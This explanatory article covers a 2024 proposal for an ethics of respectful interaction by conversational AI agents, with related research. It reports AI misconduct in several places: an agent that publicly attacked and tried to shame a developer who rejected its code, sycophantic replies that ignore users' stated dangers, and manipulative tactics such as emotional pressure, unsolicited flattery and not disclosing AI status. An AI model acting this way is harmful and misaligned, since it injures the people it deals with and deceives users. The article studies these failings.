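# The proposal by Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery for an ethics of respectful interaction by conversational AI agents

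## Why would AI agents need an ethics of interaction?

Interactional ethics evaluates how one party treats another in a conversation or continuing relationship. Lize Alberts, Geoff Keeling and Amanda McCroskery proposed it as a standard for conversational AI in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (2024). Most work on the ethics of chatbots assesses whether their outputs are accurate, useful and free of offensive content. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery argue that a chatbot can treat a user badly even when its output passes all of these tests, because the same words can be considerate in one situation and tactless in another. They expect the problem to grow as AI systems begin to approach people unasked, and they propose judging the systems' conduct by whether it respects the user.

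Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery write about LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a huge body of text to produce text, and an LLM agent is a system that uses one to converse and carry out tasks. They worry most about agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues goals and acts with some independence, including by starting conversations.

Developers commonly judge language models by whether they are helpful, honest and harmless (HHH), criteria that Amanda Askell and colleagues set out in 2021. Alberts (2024) reviews the definitions in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Designing Social Actors*. A helpful model makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, and asks follow-up questions when it needs more detail. An honest model is accurate and open about how certain it is and what it cannot do. A harmless model avoids toxic or discriminatory output and takes care over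 risky advice. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the criteria vary with culture and domain, so their position is closer to that of Alberts and colleagues than it first appears. In practice, though, evaluators mostly apply the criteria to a single prompt and response, with little information about who is asking or about their earlier exchanges with the model.

That leaves out pragmatics, which is what saying something conveys to a particular person in a particular situation, as distinct from semantics, which is what the words mean in general. "You did that all by yourself!" delights a four-year-old who has just tied her shoes. The same sentence insults a grown man who has just bought a train ticket, although it is true and none of its words are offensive. Some linguists model polite speech as a trade-off between informing listeners accurately and making them feel good, an approach reviewed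 in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025). According to *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), language models rely on "negative politeness", the hedging and deference that keep a distance, even where building rapport would suit the occasion better.

### History of the paper

The proposal began at Google, where Alberts was a student researcher in the London office from July to October 2023, during her doctorate. In an older CV, she says she worked in a team named Cerebra on a project that reviewed existing approaches to aligning language models, classified unexplored risks and proposed a framework of duties of respect. Keeling was her line manager and McCroskery a senior manager, and the paper gives their affiliation as Google Research. In her thesis, Alberts names herself as primary author and says that Keeling and McCroskery regularly discussed the structure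 with her and proofread the work.

The paper first went online on 17 January 2024 as *What Makes for a 'Good' Social Actor?*, with an abstract about dialogue agents that did not mention agentic AI. The revision of 16 May 2024 has the present title and focuses on proactive systems. Alberts's website listed the earlier version as under review at *Minds and Machines*, and her thesis lists the paper as a submission to the 2025 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. It seems never to have appeared in either place, or in any other journal or proceedings. Oxford's computer science department lists the paper with a year but no venue, and Alberts's CV, which she updated after moving to the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in April 2025, still links to the preprint. The material also forms chapters 3 and 5 of her thesis, often with a fuller argument.

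### From artefact to social actor

The argument starts from the claim that every designed object carries social meaning, because its designer made choices about who would use it. Alberts gives the example of a cinema with narrow seats and no step-free entrance. Some visitors will conclude that nobody expected them, whatever the architect intended. When a system also acts, by responding to people or doing something in their presence, they tend to read its actions as ways of treating them. A fitness watch that buzzes with a reminder just as its owner bites into a pastry can feel like a rebuke, even to an owner who knows the timing was chance.

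Two properties strengthen this reading. One is perceived agency, or how far the system's actions seem to originate with the system itself, as when it opens a conversation or refers to itself as "I". The other is perceived human-likeness, which grows with natural language, emotional phrasing, gestures and tone of voice. If the watch greets its owner by name, mentions the missed exercise and adds that this makes it sad, she is more likely to respond as though someone were disappointed in her. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery call such a system a social actor, meaning that people experience it as someone doing things to them or for them, whatever they believe about its inner life. They conclude that designers and evaluators should hold such a system to norms for treating people well.

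The paper distinguishes three nested levels of analysis. The broadest covers all designed artefacts and concerns the designer's assumptions about the user, so it includes research on biased training data. The second covers only interactive systems, where the evaluator looks at how the system's behaviour treats people over time. For example, an education app that applauds every trivial answer may leave an adult feeling patronised, even though no single instance does much harm. The narrowest covers only systems that converse in humanlike ways, where the evaluator also considers what the system's words seem to imply about how "it" sees the person.

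In the thesis, Alberts restates the levels as three dimensions of social meaning, each useful for finding a different kind of risk, and recommends applying all three to a conversational product. She cautions that a system's features do not fully determine how people react to it. Some people treat a stuffed animal as if it had feelings, while others never treat even the most advanced dialogue agent that way. Humanlike features only make a social reading more likely. This is surely more realistic than a fixed rule, but it means that no individual user can confirm or refute the theory. Testing it requires checking whether groups of people react differently to different systems.

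### Do people treat computers as social actors?

The idea that people react socially to machines comes from "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA), a 1990s research programme by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues. *Talking body* recounts that participants rated a computer more highly when the experimenters had labelled it a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them and applied gender stereotypes to machines. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) stresses that people did such things while denying that computers deserved social treatment. Reeves and Nass concluded that the reaction was automatic. They argued that human brains evolved among other humans and respond to social cues from any source, however much experience a person has with computers.

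The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer presented 20 facts about American culture, gave a multiple-choice test and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants rated its performance either on that same machine or on an identical one in the next room. People usually give kinder feedback to someone's face than to a third party, and the participants did the same with the computer. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with ten people in each group.

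Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure from the original scripts with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Both groups averaged 5.7. The sample was large enough to detect an effect far smaller than the one from 1994. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to technology only while it is new, and in the early 1990s a computer that commented on anything was unfamiliar. If so, people will also stop responding socially to chatbots as the novelty fades. In a three-week study she cites, people's ratings of a chatbot friend for intimacy and likability fell with each conversation.

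There are other possible explanations. Heyselaar notes that participants in 2022 may have assumed that the two machines shared data through the cloud, and so been polite to both. The original result could also have been an accident of a very small sample, in which case there is no effect for novelty to explain. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reported the politeness effect again, but data from Leichtmann and Nitsch's 2020 version with robots did not support it. In *One size fits all?*, researchers gave people a task that measures social mindfulness, or everyday considerateness, and found that participants did not act towards robots as they do towards humans.

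Replication has been somewhat more successful for chatbots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, partly reproduced the earlier results. Messages in a conversational, humanlike style still raised social presence, the sense of dealing with someone, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original study.

The most detailed recent test with a language model supports the claim that social cues matter. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people hold more than 2,000 exchanges with Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and, separately, of competence. For the other 57, they varied two kinds of empathy in the same way: inferring what the user feels and appearing to share the feeling.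 Each participant had 18 exchanges on a single topic, such as biology or relationship advice, and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every second one.

Moving from minimal to maximal warmth raised the chatbot's perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points. About 1.0 point of that gain came between minimal and medium warmth, and the further increase to maximal warmth made no statistically significant difference. Competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, but it affected trust more than warmth did. Trust rose by 2.3 points from minimal to maximal competence and by only 0.6 with warmth. Both kinds of empathy also made the chatbot seem more human.

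The participants were mostly students, with an average age under 21. They gave deliberate ratings, whereas CASA concerned reactions that people deny having. The study also had no human partner for comparison. It therefore shows that cues change the impression, but gives little evidence of how close that impression comes to the experience of dealing with a person.

Alberts and colleagues' argument needs only a weaker claim than CASA's. The reaction does not have to be universal, automatic or permanent, as long as many people experience conversational systems as treating them in some way, and the work on chatbots makes that plausible. The failed replications weaken the middle level of the analysis more, because a plain desktop computer that praises itself is much closer to the watches and appliances discussed there than to an LLM agent. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that the old experiments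 typically involved a single session with a fixed-rule machine, while current chatbots adapt to the user and keep a history. This is another reason not to rely on those experiments as evidence for or against the argument.

### From reaction to moral weight

People swear at printers without concluding that the printer has wronged them, so the fact that users react as if a chatbot had insulted them does not by itself show that anything morally important has happened. Alberts and colleagues base the case for good treatment on psychological evidence about wellbeing. They write that researchers now care more about how a system's behaviour harms people than about whether any attitude or intention lies behind it. An insult can hurt even if nobody meant it. This seems right, but it makes the moral claim depend on showing actual harm, which ratings of human-likeness do not measure.

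If the trouble comes from a mistaken social reading, designers could remove the cues that prompt it without making the machine any more tactful. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery would themselves replace conversation with menus and buttons for some purposes, partly so that people can use a tool without having to consider its apparent feelings. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026) goes further, arguing that chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect between persons requires, and that people who deal with them as they would with a person may offend against their own dignity. If that is correct, giving chatbots better manners could make things worse, because people could more easily slip into treating them as persons.

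Alberts and colleagues draw on standards for how people should treat one another, but the public does not simply apply those standards to machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,658 participants judged the conduct of humans and of LLMs acting on a human's behalf. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Participants considered eight of the eleven possible divisions less appropriate when an LLM made them, including every division that favoured the divider. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can refuse the offer. Participants found it no more acceptable for an LLM to refuse a low offer than for a human to do so, but they found it more acceptable for an LLM to refuse a generous one.

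These results are evidence against taking the right standard for an agent directly from human etiquette, although one-off games about money differ greatly from an ongoing conversation and the models represented someone else. In the Dictator Game, people were stricter with the machine. Some researchers now expect the standards for agents and humans to diverge further. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision of CASA in which people who spend enough time with media agents develop separate social scripts for them, which replace the ones they learned with humans.

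### Agents that start the conversation

In her 2024 thesis, Alberts conceded that LLM agents were not yet agentic because they did not pursue goals or start conversations to reach them. Some agents now do both. Phone apps had sent unprompted reminders for years before LLMs, but these were scripted, some as if from a neglected friend. In the newer systems, the model determines whether to send a message and what it contains.

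Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source projects for building personal agents, some meant as assistants and some as companions. Typically, a timer wakes the model while the user is away, and the model can then revise its notes about the user, write an account of its own day or send a message. Assistants do this to keep tasks moving, while companions do it to maintain a relationship and can message the user for that reason alone. If the user asks for quiet, some systems block the next message in code, while others rely only on a written instruction to the model. The researchers did not run the programs, so their findings describe how developers set up the agents, not how the agents behave in daily use.

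Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified companions of this kind. Nine described the agent as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before. The women understood the timers but still felt that the agent had chosen to write to them. As Feng and colleagues put it, "the wake-up was theirs, the choice was the agent's". Because the interviewees were already in long relationships with their agents, the interviews cannot show how common this feeling is, but they do show that it can persist in people who know the mechanism. This is the part of CASA that Alberts and colleagues most need.

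An agent's unprompted actions can also affect people who never chose to deal with it. Undark (2026), a science magazine, describes an agent running on a platform called OpenClaw that submitted code to the software project Matplotlib. After a developer named Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent researched him and published a personal attack on its blog, presenting a routine technical review as prejudice and trying to shame him into accepting the contribution. The person responsible for the agent later told Shambaugh, anonymously, that it had acted on its own with little oversight. The agent pursued a goal and targeted someone without being asked, so this case meets both of the conditions that were missing in 2024. However, Shambaugh was not the agent's user, and the duties that Alberts and colleagues propose concern the treatment of users.

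## How can a polite and accurate reply still harm someone?

A social-interactional harm comes from what an agent says, does or fails to do in one or more conversations. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery use "harm" broadly, for anything from physical injury to an unpleasant experience, and sort social-interactional harms into three classes. Direct harm occurs during the exchange. It can be overt, like an insult, or covert, like a reply that seems neutral or even kind and offends only because of the situation. Harmful influence comes from what a user does after the agent misleads or manipulates her. Collective harm builds up over repeated interactions, even if no single one is serious.

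| Class | Form | Examples | Do the HHH criteria cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Overt | Slurs, name-calling, contempt for a group | Yes, as harmful output |
| Direct harm | Covert | Abrupt changes of topic, sarcastic praise, unneeded help, pity, using a trans person's former name | Mostly not, apart from discriminatory language |
| Harmful influence | Misleading | Calling a toxic plant edible, claiming to have finished a task that remains undone | Yes, as dishonest or inaccurate output |
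| Harmful influence | Manipulating | "Why are you ignoring me?" | In part |
| Collective harm | Cumulative | Repeating a mistake after the user has corrected it, forgetting something important she confided | Mostly not |

Anyone applying the HHH criteria would already have been concerned about insults and false information. The proposal mainly adds dismissiveness, passive aggression, condescension, infantilisation and the whole collective class. Emotional pressure is a borderline case. "Why are you ignoring me?" contains no false statement, but it implies a hurt feeling that the software does not have, so a strict reading of honesty might rule it out.

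Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery also argue that context affects the older entries. Friends sometimes use rude names affectionately. When an agent is right 99% of the time, its rare errors can be more dangerous because the user is more likely to believe them. The argument is weaker for some entries, though. A toxic plant is dangerous to anyone who believes it is edible, whatever their relationship with the chatbot. The case for considering context as well as wording is strongest for covert and collective harm.

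### Praise for zero steps

The paper's example of passive aggression is "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" Suppose a fitness app sends this to a woman who has spent the day on the sofa. A filter that checks only the words for slurs, threats, bias and false claims would let the message through, because the number is correct and the rest is a compliment.

The offence depends on what the reader infers. People normally praise achievements, and taking no steps is not one, so she looks for another reason for the message and concludes that it is sarcastic. A man whose surgeon has ordered complete bed rest could read the same message as sincere congratulations, so the app would need to know which of them it was addressing.

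In this example, the clash between the zero and the praise is visible in the text, so a current language model would probably notice it if asked whether the message might sound sarcastic. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek, 2023) includes a better example. One participant, proud of having just climbed a mountain for the first time, received a notification that they had reached 73% of their step goal for the day. A filter that checked only the text of that message could not find the problem, because the text doesn't mention the climb.

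### What people dislike about talking machines

Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek began their research in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. They surveyed 80 adult smartphone users in English-speaking countries, who gave 84 examples of annoying notifications and 62 of annoying behaviour by other systems, such as self-checkout machines. Eleven of them then switched on nearly all their app notifications for up to a week and kept diaries of the ones that bothered them, with 125 entries in total. These eleven also gave individual interviews and joined online workshops, where groups of three or four discussed how systems such as a therapy chatbot or a robot carer should speak to people.

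The researchers divided the complaints into two kinds. "Social dark patterns" are manipulative: they use social cues to push people towards something. The participants described four such tactics:

- playing on emotions, for example by claiming to miss the user
- being pushy, through orders and nagging
- "mothering", or showing the controlling concern of a parent
- being passive-aggressive, as when the language app Duolingo sent a message from one cartoon character complaining that the user was ignoring another

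"Social anti-patterns" are mistakes made when a well-meaning designer misjudges the situation. Three factors accounted for them. Some messages ignored the person's circumstances, such as an alcohol promotion sent to someone who used to drink more than they liked. Others had a tone that did not suit the system's role, such as an investing app telling an adult "well done". Others showed obviously fake understanding or care, which people found condescending because it implied that they were easy to fool.

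Half of the survey respondents described something tactless or badly timed, while 26% mentioned pushiness and 21% emotional manipulation. Passive aggression, which the zero-steps message illustrates, has the least support. Only 6% of respondents mentioned it, mostly without a concrete example, and it did not appear in any of the diaries or interviews.

These percentages do not show how common the problems are. The study was exploratory and asked specifically for bad experiences, and Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek warn against treating it as an unbiased picture of machines that act socially. The sample was small, the researchers grouped the answers using their own judgement, and most of the material concerned scripted notifications rather than conversation. Participants reported irritation and offence, which the taxonomy counts as harm, but the researchers did not measure whether their wellbeing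 suffered. The study does show that friendly, truthful messages can offend people, and it gives realistic reasons why.

When asked for improvements, 44% of the survey respondents wanted automated systems to stay in their role as tools or services, which also complicates the case for more tactful machines. Plainer machines would remove the fake care and misplaced intimacy, but they would not have helped the mountain climber, whose notification was already plain.

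### The CURATe benchmark

*CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) shifts the focus from offence to physical and psychological danger. It tests whether a chatbot takes account of something important the user told it a few messages earlier. The ten models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, are long out of date, so the scores are of historical interest.

The user opens each conversation by mentioning a severe allergy, severe phobia, trauma trigger or physical constraint, along with three trivial facts about themselves. They then ask three unrelated trivia questions before asking excitedly about an activity that is harmless for most people but dangerous for them. In one conversation, a user with severe photosensitive epilepsy asks about going to an underground rave.

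There are five scenarios with 337 cases each. The first involves only the user. In the second, third and fourth, the user also describes one, two or three people close to them who would love the activity. The fifth introduces three people with unrelated interests as a control, since this lengthens the conversation without creating a conflict.

The model Llama 3.1 405B graded the replies. It saw only the user's constraint, the final request and the reply. A reply passed if it explicitly acknowledged the constraint and gave suitably considerate advice, even if it did not advise against the activity. A reply that ignored the constraint failed. The grader marked vague replies as unclear, including general safety warnings that never mentioned the user's particular problem. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the pass and fail grades, and agreed with 96% and 100% of them. The grader was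 also one of the ten models under test and came first, with an average of 88.4%, so an independent grader would have been better.

The average pass rate was 75.1% when the user was alone. It fell by 22.4 percentage points when one other person wanted the activity, and reached 43.2% with three such people. Llama 3.1 405B dropped from 99.5% in its best scenario to 78.4% in its worst, and Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 73.8% with the user alone to 31.9% with three conflicting preferences. Models generally did much better in the fifth scenario than in the three with conflicts, which suggests that the other people's wishes lowered the pass rates, rather than the extra text. Alberts, Lupu and colleagues interpret the failures as a form of sycophancy, a tendency to please people at the expense of their interests. Users' liking for agreeable answers may encourage it.

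The researchers also tested six models with different instructions on the scenario with two conflicting preferences. The average pass rate was 47.8% with no added instruction. Adding "Be helpful and harmless" to the request raised it only to 51.5%, while asking the model to consider the user's personal risks, sensitivities and constraints raised it to 94.6%. Evidently the models could nearly always connect the constraint with the activity, but often did not unless prompted.

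Alberts, Lupu and colleagues go too far in treating this as evidence of critical shortcomings in the "helpful and harmless" standard. Any sensible reading of "harmless" already forbids recommending a rave to someone with photosensitive epilepsy, so the models were failing to meet the standard. The more specific instruction also nearly revealed what was being tested. The results do support a narrower criticism of how models are evaluated. A test that shows a model one question at a time cannot detect this failure, because the fact that makes the answer dangerous appears earlier in the conversation.

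CURATe measures attention to danger but is a poor measure of respect. A reply could pass even if it lectured the user about her disability in the tone that disabled people often complain about. The researchers also told the models to keep their answers brief and not to ask questions, which ruled out asking whether the user felt comfortable with the plan, as a tactful friend might well have done.

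### Personal danger and newer models

Later researchers have examined the same problem on a larger scale. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) calls a reply "user-specific unsafe" if it is safe for the general population but puts a particular group of users at risk.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence of such replies in *Safe for Whom?*. They put general questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once using a specific person's profile. Professionals in healthcare and finance wrote the profiles, and some of the people described were much more vulnerable than others. The same answers typically scored 5 ("safe") for a generic user but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for a highly vulnerable one.

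This supports the central claim of the taxonomy more directly than CURATe does. The questions contained no information about the user, so the finding does not show that the models were careless. Kempermann and colleagues therefore tried adding up to five personal facts to each question, chosen either by what users said they would be likely to disclose or by what professionals considered relevant to safe advice. Neither method fully closed the gap. The researchers did not formally validate o3's ratings against expert judgement, and they caution that the exact numbers depend on how they instructed it. The effect went in the same direction for all three models and both subjects.

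A fairer test would judge an agent only on what it could have known. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes a way to do this with real conversations from four countries in the Global South. The researchers collect the lasting health-related facts that a user revealed in earlier conversations, then have a model reassess each later reply in light of them.

An agent that talks to someone for months usually cannot keep every message in view, so many systems store notes and look up the ones that seem relevant. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Keep It InMind* that this method can miss crucial facts, because the software typically searches for notes that resemble the new request. A request for a macaron recipe does not resemble a note about a tree-nut allergy, although macarons contain almond flour. On 125 tasks of this kind, GPT-5-mini gave a suitable answer 84% of the time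 when it could see the crucial fact. With the best of six memory systems supplying the facts, it did so only 14.4% of the time, even though some of those systems could recall nearly every fact when asked directly. Keeping a short profile of the user always in view raised the result to 68.8%.

A system may also fail to use a fact it has seen. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) asked systems to recall facts about invented users, then gave them tasks where those facts should matter. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99.3% of the facts users had stated outright, but acted on only about two thirds of those it remembered. Across the systems, performance was worst for health and medical facts.

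These tests differ too much from CURATe to compare scores directly, and the models they tested are no longer the latest. Still, they show that the problem persisted in models newer than those of 2024. They also suggest that users cannot check whether an agent is attentive by asking what it remembers, because it may answer correctly and then fail to use that information when it makes a recommendation.

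Using more personal information does not always make a reply better. *PersistBench* (2026) includes the case of a user who once nearly drowned and now fears deep water. The user asks for documentaries, but a word with two meanings leads the model to warn about the phobia instead of recommending any. In another case, a user wants conversation starters that will make a good impression, and the model suggests talking about hobbies related to the ones classmates bullied the user for at school. CURATe could not penalise such mistakes, because it passes a reply partly for mentioning the sensitive fact. *PReMind* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that can see the user's surroundings, does treat unwarranted warnings as failures, which is closer to what tact requires.

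### Tests of manipulative conversation

Manipulation is harder to test for than whether a model takes account of an allergy, because a manipulative message need not contain a mistake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that methods for measuring both the behaviour and its effects are still limited. A common shortcut is to have a model play the human. In *CogManip* (2026), GPT-4o plays the user in conversations with 13 models and also judges the results. This design can show what a model attempts, but not whether a person would give in or feel hurt.

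Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, stay closer to real use and cover models released as recently as September 2026. They gave 26 models 969 opening messages from an archive of real ChatGPT conversations, 322 of them unchanged and the rest rewritten. A grader checked the replies for nine kinds of behaviour. Some closely match the taxonomy, such as unsolicited praise and tactics that prolong the conversation. In others, the model pretends to be humanlike, for example by claiming to have feelings or a personal life. These resemble the fake care that annoyed smartphone users in 2022.

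The best models have improved quickly. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%, the lowest rate. GPT-6-Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, although both score higher than Grok-4.7 on a general index of ability. Extra reasoning time made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.6. CURATe's results had suggested something similar two years earlier, when the reasoning model o1-preview did well but did not come first.

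Some behaviours have been harder to correct. Even Grok-4.7 failed to say it was an AI in 53.1% of relevant checks when a user showed signs of treating it as a real person. Across all 26 models, the average failure rate was 63% for this behaviour and 54% for unsolicited praise.

These rates overstate how often the problems arise in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues selected messages that had drawn bad replies from older models. They acknowledge that a failed check indicates behaviour that earlier research associates with risk, but does not show that a user was harmed. Their standards are also open to dispute, since some people want a chatbot to express warmth.

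The researchers also ran 16 of the models on 229 longer conversations, each with two to five messages from the user. Grok-4.7 failed at least one check in 39% of them, compared with 32% of the single opening messages. Part of the increase occurs because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. Five messages are far too few to reveal the collective harms in the taxonomy, which might take weeks to build up. None of the nine checks covers condescension, so a model could pass them all and still talk down to a user.

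## What does respect require of an AI agent?

A list of faults as different as condescension, emotional pressure and forgetfulness gives designers little help with unforeseen cases. In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery therefore look for a positive standard that explains what is wrong with all of them. They choose respect, partly because people already appeal to it when they complain of feeling used, undervalued or underestimated.

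### Two kinds of respect

Many people believe that everyone deserves equal respect, but also that some people deserve more respect than others. In 1977, the philosopher Stephen Darwall reconciled these beliefs by distinguishing two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits or character, so it varies from person to person. Recognition respect means giving due weight to a feature of a person when deciding how to act. That feature can be a social position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains. For example, spectators in a courtroom stand when the judge enters, whether or not they admire her.

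Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery adopt what the philosopher Remy Debes calls the moralised sense of recognition respect. In this sense, everybody qualifies for respect by being a person. Debes considers the idea fairly new and links it to events such as the American civil rights movement and the waves of feminism. In her thesis, Alberts presents it as a belief of Western culture.

Darwall's distinction helps explain why flattery is a poor substitute for respect. An agent that calls every business plan brilliant imitates appraisal respect. It also fails to show recognition respect, because it treats the user as someone who cannot cope with an honest opinion.

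Philosophers usually regard respect as an attitude, which software may not be able to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who despises adults but, to get the car, manipulates a friend's parents by behaving respectfully towards them. In *Respectful Things* (2018), Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues avoid the difficulty by asking only that devices show respect, not that they have it. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery take a similar approach, defining respectful treatment as behaviour that suggests a recognition of the user's personhood.

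### From Kant to the clinic

The idea that people deserve respect simply as persons comes mainly from Immanuel Kant. His Formula of Humanity forbids treating anyone merely as a means to an end. The word "merely" matters because people use one another's services all the time. A passenger can use a taxi driver to reach the airport without wronging him, as long as she also treats him as someone with purposes of his own.

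Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery draw on two readings of the formula. One emphasises rational choice and supports rules such as informed consent, which requires doctors to explain a treatment and let the patient decide. The other concerns objectification, which means treating someone as a thing or a lesser being.

Cureton (2021), in *Treating Disabled Adults as Children*, describes how a person can uphold a disabled woman's rights and acknowledge her worth while speaking to her in a baby voice, finishing her sentences or rushing to help her unasked. This seems plainly disrespectful, yet it is hard to say which basic Kantian duty it breaks. Cureton answers that Kant recognised specific forms of respectful treatment as well as duties towards rational beings in general. His examples matter to the argument about chatbots because chatbots and apps already do several of the things he describes,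 such as lavishly praising a mediocre achievement.

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery also use the ethics of care, a tradition with feminist roots. It starts from particular people and their dependence on one another, whereas Kant started from a rational nature that everyone shares. Healthcare workers apply similar ideas in person-centred care, which draws on the work of the psychologist Carl Rogers. They try to understand a patient's own view of her situation, involve her in decisions and avoid treating her as a diagnosis. The proposal's requirement to treat each user as an individual who may not fit any category comes from these ideas.

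### Why ground respect in psychology?

Kant based respect on dignity, a worth that every person has unconditionally. Philosophers still disagree about what dignity is and which beings have it. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery want a foundation that researchers can measure, so they use basic psychological needs theory. This is part of self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed to explain human motivation.

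According to self-determination theory, everyone has three basic needs. Autonomy is the sense of acting willingly and with purpose. Competence is the sense of being capable and knowledgeable. Relatedness is the sense of being connected with other people, and recognised and understood by them. When people's surroundings fail to support these needs, their motivation and wellbeing suffer. Ryan and Deci maintain that the needs work in similar ways at all ages and in all cultures, which would give a Western idea of respect a much broader basis.

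Self-determination theory also explains why it matters how an agent encourages someone, as well as what the result is. Suppose a man takes a daily walk because an app makes him feel guilty when he stays in. The theory calls this introjected regulation, which means that he acts to avoid guilt or to feel proud of himself, and still experiences the pressure as coming from outside. If he comes to value the walk for his health, the motivation is more his own, and the theory predicts that he will be more likely to continue after deleting the app.

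Alberts cites a 2021 meta-analysis of health programmes by Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues that partly supports this. Improvements in health behaviour were associated with more autonomous motivation and with people's perception that others supported their needs, but not with changes in how satisfied those needs were. The result fits an ethics concerned with how people are treated, since perceived support is close to a measure of how they feel treated. These associations do not establish that a more tactful chatbot would make anyone healthier.

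The paper's first two duties concern autonomy and competence, as in the theory, but the third concerns self-worth instead of relatedness. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery do not explain the change. Self-worth and relatedness overlap, because someone who feels that others take her seriously probably feels both recognised and valuable.

The substitution makes good practical sense, because a duty to make users feel connected could encourage developers to build agents that pose as friends, which many of the smartphone users in Alberts's earlier study disliked. But evidence about relatedness does not automatically apply to self-worth. The evidence for relatedness is also the weakest of the three. Several of the evaluations that Alberts reviews found only a small, statistically non-significant effect, although relatedness seems to matter more in social settings such as workplaces.

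### Earlier proposals for respectful machines

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery were not the first to propose respect as a goal for designers. Van Kleek and colleagues described four types for smart devices in the home:

- Direct respect, also called directive respect, means following the user's settings and requests in the spirit in which she intended them.
- Obstacle respect means taking account of the user because ignoring her would hinder the device's own ends, such as earning money for its maker.
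- Recognition respect means adapting to social boundaries without instructions, for instance by not reading out the owner's calendar to a visitor.
- Care respect means supporting the user's wellbeing for her own sake.

The 2024 paper describes obstacle respect as a duty of user and company to compromise with each other. This makes it sound nobler than the original concept, which is closer to the wary regard a tennis player has for an opponent's backhand.

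Four years later, Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues (2022), in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, collected fourteen perspectives from philosophy and social theory. They considered this breadth a strength because different perspectives reveal different problems in the same product. Their examples include Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests wording for emails. It respects the user's time but leaves her less freedom to write to a friend in her own way.

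Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery object that such a broad concept leaves too much open, because designers must decide which senses of respect count and how to weigh them against each other. A collection of senses also gives no single reason why a particular kind of treatment is wrong. If respect instead has one sense, based on psychological needs, manipulation and condescension are wrong because they undermine something that people need in order to flourish.

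### The three classes of duty

The duties in the autonomy class protect the user's control over her choices and her identity. The most consequential duty for agentic AI is not to act on her behalf without permission. An agent should also let her question its suggestions and negotiate how it speaks to her. It should express uncertainty when it guesses at her wishes from her past behaviour or her age. The paper does not specify how detailed the permission must be, so it is unclear whether a user who tells an agent to "sort out my diary" has agreed to let it cancel lunch with her sister.

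To respect the user's competence, the agent should treat her as a capable equal. By default, it should speak politely and clearly, without baby talk or needless jargon, and give extra help or explanation only when she asks for it. Seymour and colleagues had already distinguished needing help from wanting it. Offering an older man a seat on the bus is considerate, but he may take it as a sign that he looks frail.

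Taken literally, the rule about waiting would prevent an agent from warning someone with photosensitive epilepsy about strobe lights at a rave. But another duty in the same class requires the agent to communicate facts that may affect the user's choices. The sensible reading is that the agent should volunteer important facts briefly, without lecturing.

The self-worth class requires the agent to treat the user's experiences and thoughts as worth taking seriously. It should remember sensitive subjects so that it does not upset her by raising them again, and it should not dismiss what she says. It should express regret only if it can show that regret in its behaviour, for example by learning from the mistake. This is hard for systems that can recall a fact and still fail to act on it. An agent that keeps repeating an error would do better to admit that it cannot retain the correction than to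 apologise each time.

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery offer the entries as prompts for thinking about a situation, not as specific guidelines for behaviour. This makes the strict wording of some entries easier to accept. It also means that nobody can establish whether an agent is respectful by checking it against the list.

### Building the duties into an agent

The first design proposal is to write the duties into a model's constitution, a set of principles that the model uses to criticise and correct its own answers. The agent would then look for potentially disrespectful behaviour during a conversation. Developers would have to translate the duties into recognisable actions, perhaps using psychologists' measures of support for basic needs.

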